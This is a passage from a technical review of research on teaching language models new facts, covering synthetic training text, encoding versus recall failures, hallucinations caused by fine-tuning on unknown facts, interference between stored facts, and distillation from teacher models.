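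The student was Llama 3.1 8B, and a model of the same size generated the synthetic text. The main test, SimpleWikiQA, consists of 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers have a source in Wikipedia. The other test, FinanceBench, contains questions about companies' financial filings. Each synthetic method produced 3.5 to 4 billion words of training text, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA, % correct | FinanceBench, % correct |
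|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Question-answer pairs | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, told of the test | 66.3 | 25.2 |

On SimpleWikiQA, the best result is about what the untrained model scored with the right document in its prompt. Paraphrases stopped helping early and question-answer pairs levelled off later, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. In a sample of 100 questions, the question-answer pairs covered the most answers, so coverage doesn't explain Active Reading's advantage. Lin and colleagues think Active Reading did better because its texts were more varied, with less overlap between them. They report only the share of correct answers, so the remaining third of responses could be false answers or abstentions.

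The ranking in this table depends partly on how the question-answer pairs are written. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, tested similar methods on QuALITY and found that Llama 3.1 8B learned more per token from question-answer pairs than from any kind of synthetic document written by a model of the same size. Their answers included a short explanation, while Lin and colleagues kept answers as brief as possible. Pairs without explanations did poorly in the newer study too. Yang and colleagues also saw a sharp improvement from only 28 million tokens of question-answer pairs. The pairs cost more than $5,000 to generate because GPT-4 had to process a long article for each short batch of output.

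In the newer study, the gains from EntiGraph, Active Reading, paraphrases and question-answer pairs all levelled off by 700 million tokens when each was used alone. This differs from the original EntiGraph result, perhaps because Llama models wrote the text instead of GPT-4. A half-and-half mix of question-answer pairs and Active Reading documents restored the log-linear trend and reached 67.0% on QuALITY. Prompting for documents that focus on a particular question raised this to 68.2%.

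Even pairs about unrelated medical records made the QuALITY documents more useful. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result with questions in pretraining, since the model partly learns from the pairs how to get from a question to a stored fact. Han and colleagues also found that leaving the title and the author or company out of the training text lowered accuracy. A passage that uses only "she" or "the company" has the same weakness as the sentence about Anya's job.

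The articles behind SimpleWikiQA make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues included 4 and then 16 times as many articles, recall of the original ones fell substantially. A higher learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) and much more ordinary pretraining text eventually restored it, though they don't know why the pretraining text helped. Before recall recovered, the errors were typical hallucinations. For example, when asked who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one version of the model answered Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in another year.

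The final model, WikiExpert, had 8 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens of Active Reading text from 6 million Wikipedia articles and an equal amount of ordinary text. It answered 23.5% of SimpleQA correctly, up from 7.3%, and beat Llama's 405-billion-weight model, which scored 17.1%. It also lost some ability in mathematics and programming. A model that specialises in a few thousand articles can evidently recall them far better than a model of the same size that covers all of Wikipedia.

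In a later proposal, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), a model learns which texts to study. It generates practice texts, a copy of the model trains on each one, and the text earns a reward only if the copy then performs better.

### Missing facts and facts out of reach

Injection makes most sense when a model gives a wrong answer because it lacks the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) measures how often this happens. It distinguishes encoding failures, where the weights do not hold the fact, from recall failures, where the model can produce the fact in its original context but cannot reliably answer questions about it. Ordinary accuracy tests count both as the same error.

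The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence in one test and answer a question in another. To check recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the item that came later in the source, such as the club where Oasis played their first gig, and two gave the club and asked for the band. Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its graded answers were correct. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either encoding test, and as known only if it passed all four recall questions.

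Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11 to 12% when they wrote out intermediate steps first ("thinking"). Partial answers and abstentions were rare and did not count towards the grades, so almost all of these failures were false answers.

The test for encoding is deliberately easier than the test for recall, which widens the gap between the two. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes any one test when given the passage, but it counts as recalled only if the model passes all four without it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on the direct questions and 74% on the reversed ones, so the failure rate is closer to 17% for someone who asks only direct questions. The passage might also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that it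 made easy to guess.

Even so, other results in the study suggest the distinction is real. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts in the first group, compared with 84.6% in the second. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from a list, which suggests the link existed but the model could not use it to produce the name. With thinking, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

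Injecting well-documented public facts again is a poor first remedy for a large model that gets them wrong. At most 5% of the Wikipedia facts were missing from the best models, and thinking fixed more errors than filling that gap could. Calderon and colleagues expect further gains from training that improves recall, but such training may not always work once a model has learned the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models that had seen only one biography per person could recite facts but not answer questions about them, even after fine-tuning on questions. Those models were tiny and trained on artificial data. In the 13 larger models, rewording a question had no significant effect, perhaps because their training data already contained many wordings. Some recall failures may still need new training text, and injection methods would then serve to make facts the model already has easier to recall.

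Small models more often lack the facts altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion weights failed to encode 85% of facts, while the one with 27 billion failed to encode 23%. An 8-billion-weight model for a specialised subject is therefore a more promising candidate for injection. But the gains from Active Reading may not all come from newly stored facts. The SimpleWikiQA facts came from Wikipedia, which the student had probably already seen in pretraining, and Lin and colleagues did not check beforehand which facts it had encoded.

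A large model can also lack facts from private documents, obscure texts or recent events. GPT-4's score on QuALITY rose from 51.3% to 86.1% when its prompt included the relevant text, so the model either had not stored much of the information in its weights or could not recall it. Larger models need less text to learn from. Han and colleagues estimate that, to match retrieval on QuALITY, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights needs 102 times as much synthetic text as source text, while one with 1.7 billion needs 813 times as much as the source. By their formula for compute, which includes a 70-billion-weight model writing the text, injection into the smaller model would take about five times as much compute as injection into the larger one.

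## When learning new facts causes new errors

Training a model on new facts can make it give wrong answers about facts it previously got right. Tests limited to the injected facts don't detect these errors. The studies below test other facts, and most of them use "hallucination" narrowly, to mean a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This definition excludes, for example, an invented birthday for someone the model never had any information about.

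### Sorting questions by what a model knows

To study the effect, researchers need to know which facts are new to the model. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). The paper applied it to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023, using EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from Wikidata triples.

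The model answered each question under ten different prompts, each of which began with four worked examples. For each prompt, it gave one greedy answer, taking the most likely token at every step, and 16 random samples. That makes 170 answers per question, which SliCK sorts into four categories:

| Category | Greedy answers | Example question and answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | 24% |
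| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right, but some random samples are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right, and neither are the samples | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | 36% |

The Unknown label is fairly reliable. After fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of Unknown test questions correctly. SliCK measures recall, though, so some Unknown facts may be encoded but not recalled, in Calderon and colleagues' terms.

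### Unknown facts are learned late and at a cost

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions and answers, varying the share that was Unknown. The test questions were about other subjects, so the model could answer them only from what it learned in pretraining.

The model learned the Known examples (the first three categories together) quickly and the Unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on questions outside the training set peaked after five to ten passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes it could reproduce every training answer, but its accuracy on other questions had dropped, and the drop was larger when more of the training set was Unknown. Removing the Unknown examples barely changed the peak accuracy but prevented most of the later decline.

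A simple regression describes the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K is the share of the training set made up of Known examples that the model has learned so far, and U is the corresponding share for Unknown examples. If the model learns Unknown examples amounting to a tenth of the training set, it loses about 0.8 points of accuracy. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. For seven kinds of question that did not appear in training, the coefficients were smaller, 3.2 and −3.0, but had the same signs. Learning where unfamiliar places are can therefore slightly worsen a model's answers about who founded a company.

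These averages understate the damage to well-known facts, because a third of the test questions were Unknown and the model would have gotten them wrong anyway. When every training example was Unknown, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

The obvious precautions are to stop training early or to filter out Unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 matched their instruction-training examples to what the model knew from pretraining. But keeping only the best-known facts filters out useful examples. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown ones, because the model got better at recalling facts it had only partly known.

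A third option is refusal tuning, which replaces the answers in Unknown training examples with "I don't know". The team tried this on a training set in which half the examples were Unknown. With ordinary labels, the model answered every test question, getting 43% right and 57% wrong at the best stopping point. With the new labels, it got about 36% right and 22% wrong and abstained on 41%.

### Falling back on a blind guess

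The Unknown examples also affect how a model responds to questions it can't answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on the training loss. When a training question is about something the model doesn't know, the model's weights contain little that links the question to its answer, but the model can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions look like as a group. They call this a "blind guess" and suggest that models fall back on it whenever a question is unfamiliar.

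Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four-option questions. In one training set, the correct answer to unfamiliar questions was always B or C, while the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across all four letters. On familiar test questions, the fine-tuned model favoured the correct letter. The less familiar the question, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C.

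The same thing happened on TriviaQA, where answers are free text. A model trained on the true answers to unfamiliar questions gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions were labeled "I don't know" instead, the model abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. Putting the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions produced a model that abstained at about the same rate however familiar the question was, so the effect depends on which questions carry the label.

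Reward models have the same weakness. A reward model is a network that scores another model's outputs during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Kang and colleagues trained one version on biographies by GPT-3.5 and another on biographies by Llama 2, with scores based on how many facts were true. GPT-3.5's biographies contained true facts that Llama 2 hadn't learned, so the first version learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. In Llama 2's own biographies, unfamiliar claims were mostly false, so the second version learned to give them low scores. After reinforcement learning, 53% of the facts in Llama 2's biographies were true with the first version and 64% with the second, compared with 47% after SFT alone. The second version led to about as many true facts as the first, but far fewer false ones.

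### What happens inside the model

A standard language model alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, for example from a person's name to the place where the answer begins. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and much research suggests that they store facts. Researchers disagree about whether learning new facts disrupts the attention layers or the feed-forward layers.

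Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model with 44 million weights on invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. As soon as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training text, it also began making confident wrong predictions about people who weren't in it. When the team fine-tuned it on new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies (replay) reduced how much the model eventually forgot but didn't prevent the initial collapse. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did no such damage, so the new facts caused the collapse, rather than further training itself.

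The model's attention patterns barely changed during the collapse, and Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced it in a tiny network with no attention layers. They conclude that new facts mainly corrupt the feed-forward layers.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a change in attention. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about known people, but in each run they used unknown people for the questions about one attribute. They tested the model on other known people. When the unknown facts were universities, accuracy on university questions was 17.9%, compared with 44.2% when all the training facts were known. For birth years, it was 25.2%, compared with 54.9%. Accuracy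 on the other three attributes fell by at most about three percentage points. The scores count exact matches and don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

A few unknown facts did much more harm when they were the only training examples of their type. If 5% of the facts in a dataset are new, it may therefore be riskier for them to include every birth year than to be spread evenly across types.

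The damaged models attended less to the name in the question when they began the answer. Penalizing changes to the attention layers' output restored much of the lost accuracy on the affected attribute, which suggests that attention is part of the cause. These results are hard to reconcile with the stable attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues saw, but their model was far smaller and was trained only on biographies.

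The errors spread mainly between questions with similar wording. After the model trained on questions about unknown people, such as whether a person's birth year was odd, accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with nearly the same words but a different meaning, such as whether the year was even. It fell by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) offers a different hypothesis for why SFT may worsen hallucination, in which similarity of meaning between prompts plays a large part.

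Dang and colleagues also tested a simple fix, KnownPatch, which saves some known facts for the end of training. When known facts made up the last 20% of the training data and the rest were unknown, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same known facts into the rest of the data worked less well. KnownPatch also helped with attributes that the final batch didn't cover, so it does more than reinforce particular facts.

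Continued pretraining can cause the same problem as SFT. In a short run on new facts, the losses in accuracy were fairly mild, but they became severe when training used more updates. With one example per update instead of 16, accuracy on birth years was 1.9% after training on unknown birth years and 41.9% after training on known ones.

### Learning new facts while keeping old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat the errors as forgetting and try remedies from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn one task after another. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions of four types, such as which country a place is in, and tested it on other HighlyKnown questions of the same types.

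Under ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on these held-out questions rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall this way without the Unknown questions. The table gives final accuracy for each kind of training.

| Training | New facts, % correct | Held-out old facts, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8 |
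| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts by keeping the model from learning new ones. This is useful for teaching a format or a style, but it rules the method out for knowledge injection. The protection may also depend on the model. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, training all the attention weights worked as well as training any one part of them. But according to a passage in the paper's appendix, which follows results for models of 7 and 8 billion weights, training all of them is not enough to prevent forgetting, and only training a single part works.

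Self-distillation allowed the model to learn nearly as many new facts while losing only about two points from the peak. The teacher is a copy of the model, frozen after one pass over the known facts, when it has learned the question format but nothing new. It has no document or other extra information, unlike the teacher in self-distillation from a document. The student trains on the full set with the loss

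L = L_task + λ L_distill

L_distill = τ² × average over tokens of KL(T_τ ‖ S_τ)

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss. T_τ and S_τ are the teacher's and student's probabilities after their raw scores are divided by a temperature τ. Values of τ below 1 sharpen the distribution. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5. This is off-policy distillation with the forward KL, as defined in the first section.

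It may seem strange that a student can learn facts from training that also ties it to a teacher that lacks them. A small calculation shows why it can. Suppose the training set places an invented city, Bergadena, in Greece, while the teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.6, Greece 0.1 and other countries 0.3. SFT alone pushes Greece towards 1 and everything else towards 0. With λ = 1 and, for simplicity, τ = 1, the combined loss is lowest halfway between the hard label and the teacher's distribution:

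S(Greece) = (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55

S(Italy) = (0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.30

Greece is now the most likely answer, but the student has moved only half as far from the teacher. With the study's setting of τ = 0.5, the new answer's probability is also above one half.

Restricting the weights directly was much less effective. Kaplan and colleagues tried several penalties on the size or movement of the weights, as well as LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. At their best settings, these methods left held-out accuracy between 80% and 83%. Applying the distillation penalty to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens worked as well as applying it to the full vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The model's ranking of plausible answers therefore seems to be what needs protecting.

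The larger models behaved similarly. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B ended 11 to 12 points below the known-facts-only version under ordinary fine-tuning and 2 to 3 points below it with self-distillation.

Accuracy fell more on less securely known facts. In the small model, accuracy on MaybeKnown questions fell from about 64% to 43% under ordinary fine-tuning and to 58% with self-distillation. WeaklyKnown questions were an exception. Accuracy on them began at 15 to 17% and stayed near 14% under ordinary fine-tuning, but dropped to 4 or 5% when the training set contained only HighlyKnown facts. Filtering out new facts can therefore lower accuracy on facts the model barely knew, which fits the earlier finding that MaybeKnown examples are useful in training.

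### A test on ordinary instructions

Because few developers fine-tune on lists of isolated facts, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Llama-3.3-70B picked out the examples that contained facts, and the team turned some of these into test questions. Before fine-tuning, the small Qwen model had reliably answered 229 of them correctly. Llama also compared the model's responses to 200 other instructions with reference responses. The preferred rate below is how often it judged the model's response to be better.

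| Training | Old facts, % correct at end | Fall from the best score in any run | Preferred rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | – | 38.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5 | 7.4 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2 | 1.7 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0 | 0.9 points | 47.2% |

The results point in the same direction as the main experiment, but the evidence is weaker than the third column suggests. Ordinary fine-tuning reached the best score, 86.9%, after its third pass, and stopping then would have kept as many facts as either remedy. Even with the later passes, it ended only 2.6 points below its starting score, a loss of about six of the 229 questions. The differences in preferred rate between ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation are also about as large as the variation between repeated tests of the same model.

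### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for why learning one fact can damage a model's knowledge of another. The first is that fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question, whether or not the model has the relevant knowledge, so the model learns to answer without using the knowledge it has stored. The second is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts displace old ones as it fills up. The third is interference, in which learning a new fact changes the model's answers to questions about similar things.

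To separate the possible causes, the team taught the model to place invented locations in real countries, always using the question "Which country is X located in?" Some locations had city-like names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If habit or capacity were the main cause, learning either kind of name should do similar damage.

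With a million new facts, city-like names lowered accuracy on held-out real places by as much as 39 points. Random identifiers lowered it by between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. The model learned every new fact in both conditions, and the questions had identical wording, so neither incomplete learning nor the spread through shared wording that Dang and colleagues describe can explain the difference.

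The team also replaced one or two pieces of each city-like name with random ones and taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind. The results fell between those for city-like names and those for random names. The team then measured the cosine similarity between the original model's internal activations for these names and its activations for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

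| Name | Cosine with real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting in this setting. It is also evidence against limited capacity as the cause at this scale, since a model with 1.5 billion weights could store a million new facts with little loss. A much larger set of facts might still exhaust its capacity.

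### How Bergadena can move Milan to Greece

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simplified model of memory. Each subject x has a key kₓ, a vector that represents it inside the network. Each possible answer y has a direction u_y in the network's output. The memory is a matrix W, the sum of one product for each stored fact:

W = Σ u_answer(x) kₓᵀ

To answer a question about x, the model computes a score for every y and picks the highest:

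s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ

It places Milan correctly as long as Italy has the highest score. Now take one training step on the new fact that Bergadena is in Greece. With cross-entropy loss and learning rate η, the step changes the memory by

ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

Here ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for Bergadena. The step therefore raises the score of Greece and lowers the scores of the answers that the model had preferred. Its effect on Milan comes from putting ΔW in the place of W in the score:

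Δs_y(Milan) = η × [u_yᵀ (u_Greece − ū)] × [k_Bergadenaᵀ k_Milan]

The first bracket depends on the answers, and the second is the overlap between the two cities' keys. If the keys have length 1, the overlap is their cosine similarity.

The earlier probabilities for Bergadena were 0.6 for Italy, 0.1 for Greece and 0.3 for the rest. If the answer directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the first bracket is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for Greece and −0.6 for Italy. Italy's lead over Greece in the question about Milan then shrinks by 1.5η times the overlap. This is 1.05η for an overlap of 0.7 but only 0.075η for an overlap of 0.05, so the same reduction would take 14 such steps at the smaller overlap.

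When the new places are in many different countries, their effects on Milan partly cancel, as in a random walk. What remains grows with the square root of S, the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan's key and those of all the new places. This leads to a rough formula:

probability of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η √(S / d)))

Here m is the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning, d is the number of dimensions in the keys, and g is a decreasing function. Facts with a small lead should be easier to forget, which matches the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts. The model may also explain why self-distillation works better than penalties on the weights. Interference changes the answer scores, and the distillation term directly opposes those changes, while a penalty on the weights restricts harmful and harmless changes alike.

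The formula puts the four kinds of name in the right order, but it fails when the cosines from the table are used to compare different numbers of facts. A million random identifiers with a mean cosine of 0.45 give an S of at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000. For 10,000 city-like names, S can't exceed 10,000, because no squared cosine is above 1. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the city-like names caused a drop of 10.3. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to all inputs and doesn't affect which facts the model retrieves. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and use it only to predict orderings.

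How much the answers matter is also unclear. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests with a million facts, using real countries, invented ones or random labels as answers made little difference. Scores fell by 38 to 41 points when the facts were about city-like place names, and by about 4 when they were about random identifiers. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that answers had a stronger effect in models trained on invented biographies. When the new facts overlapped with only one of two sets of old facts, recall of the other set collapsed and then returned, although training never revisited it. When only the new answers were changed, so that the new facts overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly and steadily. The recovery in the first case suggests that the old facts were still in the weights during the collapse, but the model couldn't recall them.

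### Questions the model never knew

The experiment with invented places is evidence against a habit of guessing as the main reason the model forgets known facts. Both kinds of name trained the model to state a country for a place it had never encountered, but only the city-like names caused much forgetting. However, the held-out questions were all ones the model could answer reliably before fine-tuning, and a habit of guessing would show mainly on questions it could never answer.

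A model that has learned the countries of a million random identifiers might well name a country for an identifier it has never seen. Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that models do learn to guess in this way. This is compatible with interference, because the same training set can both make a model forget where Milan is and teach it to guess about places that were not in its training data.

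There is also no reason to expect self-distillation towards a snapshot to stop the guessing, because the snapshot was trained only on questions followed by answers, and the penalty keeps the student close to it. To test whether the remedy reduces these invented answers, researchers would have to ask questions that the model could not answer either before or after training, and count how often it abstained.

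## Learning from a larger model's answers and probabilities

The teacher in Kaplan and colleagues' remedy was a frozen copy of the student, so it could help the student retain old facts but could not teach it new ones. A larger teacher usually contains facts that its student lacks, and the student can learn them from the teacher's written answers or token probabilities. Some researchers expect a teacher's probabilities to make students less overconfident and therefore less likely to state falsehoods. Others expect a student that copies a more knowledgeable model to learn to guess, and so to hallucinate more.

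### Answers, probabilities and temperature

A developer can copy answers by sending prompts to the teacher, saving the responses and training the student on them with ordinary SFT. This needs only text, so it works even with commercial models whose owners keep the probabilities private. Matching probabilities requires the teacher's raw score for every possible next token, and the usual loss works only if both models divide text into the same tokens.

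As in Kaplan and colleagues' method, the software divides the raw scores z by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities:

T_τ(a) = exp(z_a / τ) / Σ exp(z_b / τ)

At τ = 1 these are the teacher's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks the less likely tokens. Developers often combine this with the ordinary loss on a reference answer. If y is the reference token and α is the weight on the teacher, the combined loss is

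L = −log S(y) + α CE(T_τ, S_τ)

*Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates soft labels with the unfinished sentence "The student did well in". Suppose the reference text continues with "physics", and the teacher's raw scores are 4 for "physics", 3 for "maths", 2 for "assignments" and 0 for "arts".

| Next word | Hard label | Soft label, τ = 1 | Soft label, τ = 2 | Lowest combined loss, τ = 1, α = 1 |
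|---|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 1 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| maths | 0 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| assignments | 0 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| arts | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The last column is halfway between the hard and soft labels, as in the Bergadena example. With α = 10, the student's best probability for "physics" would be 0.69, close to the teacher's. With α = 0.01, it would be 0.997, so the teacher would have almost no influence.

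One student is very confident and gives the four words probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, while another matches the teacher at τ = 1. The confident student has a lower hard-label loss (0.11 against 0.42) but a higher soft-label loss (1.14 against 0.89), so training on hard labels favours the confident student and training on soft labels favours the one that matches the teacher.

### From overconfidence to hallucination

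With a hard label, "maths" is entirely wrong, although it is a reasonable continuation. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a student trained on many such labels learns to put too much probability on one word even when the context leaves several open, and that this overconfidence leads to fluent falsehoods. In their view, soft labels from a capable teacher would prevent this by keeping some probability on the alternatives.

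Whether hard labels make a student overconfident depends on how much text it sees. If "The student did well in" appeared a thousand times with different endings, the hard labels would average out to a realistic distribution. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* that training on tokens sampled from a teacher has the same objective, on average, as matching its probabilities with the forward KL. The two methods can give different results when data or the student's capacity is limited. Pretraining uses hard labels on vast amounts of text, and according to Kalai and colleagues, it pushes a model's probabilities to match that text. Overconfidence from hard labels is therefore a more plausible worry in fine-tuning, where a student may see each context only once, or several times with the same ending.

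The argument that reducing overconfidence also reduces hallucination is weaker. If a student's probability for a wrong birthday falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and no other date is more likely, software that picks the most likely token still writes the wrong date. Lower confidence prevents the error only if the right date becomes more likely than the wrong one or the system abstains when its confidence is low. Much of the uncertainty in a soft label also concerns wording, as with "physics" and "maths", rather than whether a statement is true.

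### The test on news summaries

Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on three pairs of chat models. Llama 2 7B learned from Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B from Qwen 2.5 32B. They fine-tuned each teacher on Dolly, a public set of instructions and responses, and then trained its student on the same data with the combined loss at τ = 1. For comparison, they also trained the same students on that data with hard labels alone.

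The students then summarised news articles from two collections they had not trained on, CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM, to test their faithfulness to a supplied text. Two automatic measures were used. For factual consistency, a model judges whether the article supports the summary. For factual rate, a classifier uses how much attention the student gives the article compared with the text it has already written. The table uses the largest α reported for each student, which was 10 for Llama 2 and 1 for the others.

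| Student | Articles | Consistency, hard labels | Consistency, combined loss | Factual rate, hard labels | Factual rate, combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | CNN/Daily Mail | 86.3 ± 1.2 | 87.7 ± 0.4 | 94.8 ± 1.3 | 93.9 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | XSUM | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 76.2 ± 1.5 | 91.2 ± 3.2 | 89.7 ± 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CNN/Daily Mail | 93.5 ± 0.5 | 93.8 ± 0.2 | 80.7 ± 2.2 | 78.0 ± 3.9 |
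| Llama 3.1 8B | XSUM | 79.2 ± 1.3 | 80.9 ± 0.1 | 59.1 ± 1.4 | 59.6 ± 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CNN/Daily Mail | 92.3 ± 0.9 | 92.5 ± 1.0 | 89.5 ± 0.7 | 90.2 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | XSUM | 76.0 ± 0.9 | 77.6 ± 0.5 | 71.6 ± 2.2 | 73.6 ± 1.9 |

Factual consistency rose in all six rows, but factual rate rose in three and fell in three. For Llama 2 on XSUM, factual consistency rose 2.4 points while factual rate fell 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by saying that factual rate was designed to detect hallucination, while factual consistency tends to give higher scores for surface similarity. If they are right, the drop in factual rate is better evidence about hallucination than the rise in consistency.

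The ± figures are standard deviations across runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. Every change in factual rate is smaller than the larger of its two standard deviations, and so are two of the six changes in consistency. Soft labels may still have had an effect, because some of the spread comes from the settings themselves, and comparing runs with matching settings might show a clearer effect. The three gains in consistency on XSUM are the best evidence for the method. For the two newer students, consistency barely changed at an α of 0.01 or 0.1, as one would expect if the teacher's probabilities caused the gain at an α of 1.

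The Llama 2 gain, the largest in the table, may come partly from different training text. Its distillation runs also used responses written by the teacher, while the comparison runs apparently used only Dolly's original responses. The study also doesn't report how the chat models scored before training on Dolly. Fine-tuning may have made them less faithful, in which case distillation may only have reduced that loss.

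In the example the paper highlights, a Qwen student trained on hard labels responds to an article about the rugby player Josh Strauss with a history of the club Sale Sharks, almost none of which is in the article. The student trained with soft labels stays close to the text but adds that Strauss signed a "two-year contract", although the article as printed doesn't mention the contract's length. Nguyen and colleagues call this a minor refinement, but it is a hallucination by their own definition. The example comes from the α = 0.1 setting, where average consistency on XSUM rose by only 0.4 points.

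The team didn't use human raters, test for factuality errors, or report how many answers were correct, wrong or declined. Even so, Alansari and Luqman's survey lists the study as evidence that distillation reduces hallucination in general. Nguyen and colleagues more cautiously say that soft labels might do more in pretraining, where Meta used them for Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 70B as the teacher, but that their effect on hallucination there is undocumented.

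### Tokens that must be exact

Wang and colleagues found that removing hard labels from the combined loss lowered students' average accuracy on tests of reasoning and general knowledge. With Qwen 2.5 7B teaching a 3B student, accuracy was 53.6% with a fixed mixture of hard and soft labels, 51.9% with soft labels alone and 52.5% with only hard labels written by the teacher. With Llama 3.1 8B teaching a 1B student, the figures were 24.2%, 23.3% and 16.4%.

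They explain this by dividing the positions in a text into two kinds. At a "bridge", such as a plus sign in a calculation, one wrong token can ruin everything after it. At a "garden", such as the choice between "great" and "excellent", several tokens will do. Soft labels preserve variety at gardens but leave some probability on dangerous tokens at bridges, while hard labels concentrate probability on the teacher's choice. Adding hard labels made students match the teacher less closely on the teacher's text, but reduced the extra mismatch that appeared when students continued from their own text.

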